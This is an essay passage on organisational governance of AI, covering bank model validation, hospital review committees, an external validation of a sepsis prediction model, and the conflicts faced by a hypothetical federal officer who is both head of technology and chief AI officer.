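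The cuts to civilian-harm staff came before the strike, but that doesn't show they caused it. American forces also killed civilians by mistake when they had more of these specialists, and outdated intelligence can mislead even a well-staffed team. To judge the effect of the cuts, investigators would need to know whether anyone was responsible for checking that the building was still a military target, whether that person noticed the school, and who received any warning. If nobody was assigned to check, staffing would be a likely cause. If someone warned a commander who went ahead anyway, more specialists might have made no difference unless they had the power to stop the strike.

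### Banks and hospitals

In a large bank, the business unit that wants an AI system usually has to register it and explain its purpose. A separate validation team then tests it, and can reject it or limit its use, for example to loans below a certain size. If the unit objects, a risk committee typically decides. American regulators expected this kind of review, known as "effective challenge", for purchased models too. If a vendor refuses to reveal how its model works, the bank has to rely more on comparing the model's predictions with what customers later do.

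Hospital procedures are less standardised. Many hospitals use a committee of doctors, technology staff and lawyers, while the security and purchasing departments can each block a contract for their own reasons. A doctor can usually ignore an AI system's advice about a patient but can't remove the system from the ward.

An organisation that uses an AI system can learn things about it that the vendor may not. One example is a system used in hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the system against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time. The vendor had reported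 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%. At the usual alarm setting, the system missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alarm in eight was correct.

The Michigan researchers found this out from patients' records, without seeing inside the model. A hospital's safety staff may know much less than the developer about how a system works, but much more about how well it works in their hospital, if someone there checks. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. At the hospitals that had not, even a committee with a full veto would have had only the vendor's figures to judge by.

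There is more survey data on who oversees AI in companies than on who can refuse it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), 28% of respondents at organisations that use AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing its governance, and 17% said the board was. The chief executive's involvement was among the factors most closely linked to higher reported profits from AI. That is a reason to involve the chief executive, but it isn't evidence about safety. A chief executive who expects AI to raise profits also has the same conflict of interest as a federal AI officer.

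### One officer with two jobs

A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits illustrates when this conflict matters. Its chief information officer is also its chief AI officer, and the agency's head has told her to increase the number of AI tools in use from 44 to 50 by the end of the year. One of the six new tools would suggest which claims need closer scrutiny.

An agency first has to decide whether to buy an AI system, and an official who is both its chief information officer and its AI officer can set conditions on the purchase. A 2014 US law requires the chief information officers of major federal agencies to approve technology contracts, so this official can refuse approval until the vendor shares its test results and promises notice before it changes the model. An AI officer who is not also the chief information officer would have to persuade someone else to do this.

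Next, the manager of the claims programme sends her a note arguing that the tool isn't high-impact, because a caseworker makes every final decision. The argument is weak, since OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and caseworkers with 48 seconds per claim will mostly follow the tool. But accepting the note brings her one tool closer to her target, while if she overrules the manager, the tool will need an impact assessment and more testing, and will probably miss the deadline.

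She could also certify the tool as a pilot, which wouldn't have to meet the full requirements. Trying it in two offices for six months is a sensible way to learn about it. But the pilot would also count as one of her 50 tools, and after six months she would be the one to decide whether another six still counts as "limited" duration.

If she does order a full assessment, the reviewer must be someone who didn't help develop the tool. That person could still work in her technology department and depend on her for promotion.

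Suppose appeals then show that the tool wrongly flags people with rare illnesses twice as often as other claimants. As head of technology, she can switch it off within the hour, which a separate AI officer might not be able to do. She would also have to tell the agency's head that she had missed the target because of a tool she had approved.

Her career may push her the same way. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* found that the post mostly reinforced the existing careers of the 27 former officers it studied. A technology manager will probably stay in that work, and future employers are more likely to ask about the AI systems she introduced than the ones she stopped.

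An AI officer who is also head of technology has useful control over contracts and can switch tools off. Combining the jobs is most harmful when she judges whether a tool is high-impact, whether to allow a pilot and whether to waive a requirement. A large agency could leave contracts and the power to switch tools off with the head of technology, and appoint a separate AI officer, reporting to the agency's deputy head, to make those judgements. AI officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that a dedicated post has advantages. The new officer would need the right to see the technology department's records and her own budget, or she could end up with most of her posts empty, like the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division.

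A small agency may not have enough work for two people. It could keep one officer and require the deputy head to countersign pilots and waivers. The General Services Administration similarly sends waiver requests to a senior board as well as to its AI officer, although the AI officer co-chairs that board.

Changing the target would be easier than changing the organisation chart. If a tool counted towards the target of 50 only after passing its review, the officer would gain nothing by calling it low-impact or leaving it in a pilot. She would still want a lenient review, so the reviewer should come from outside her department.
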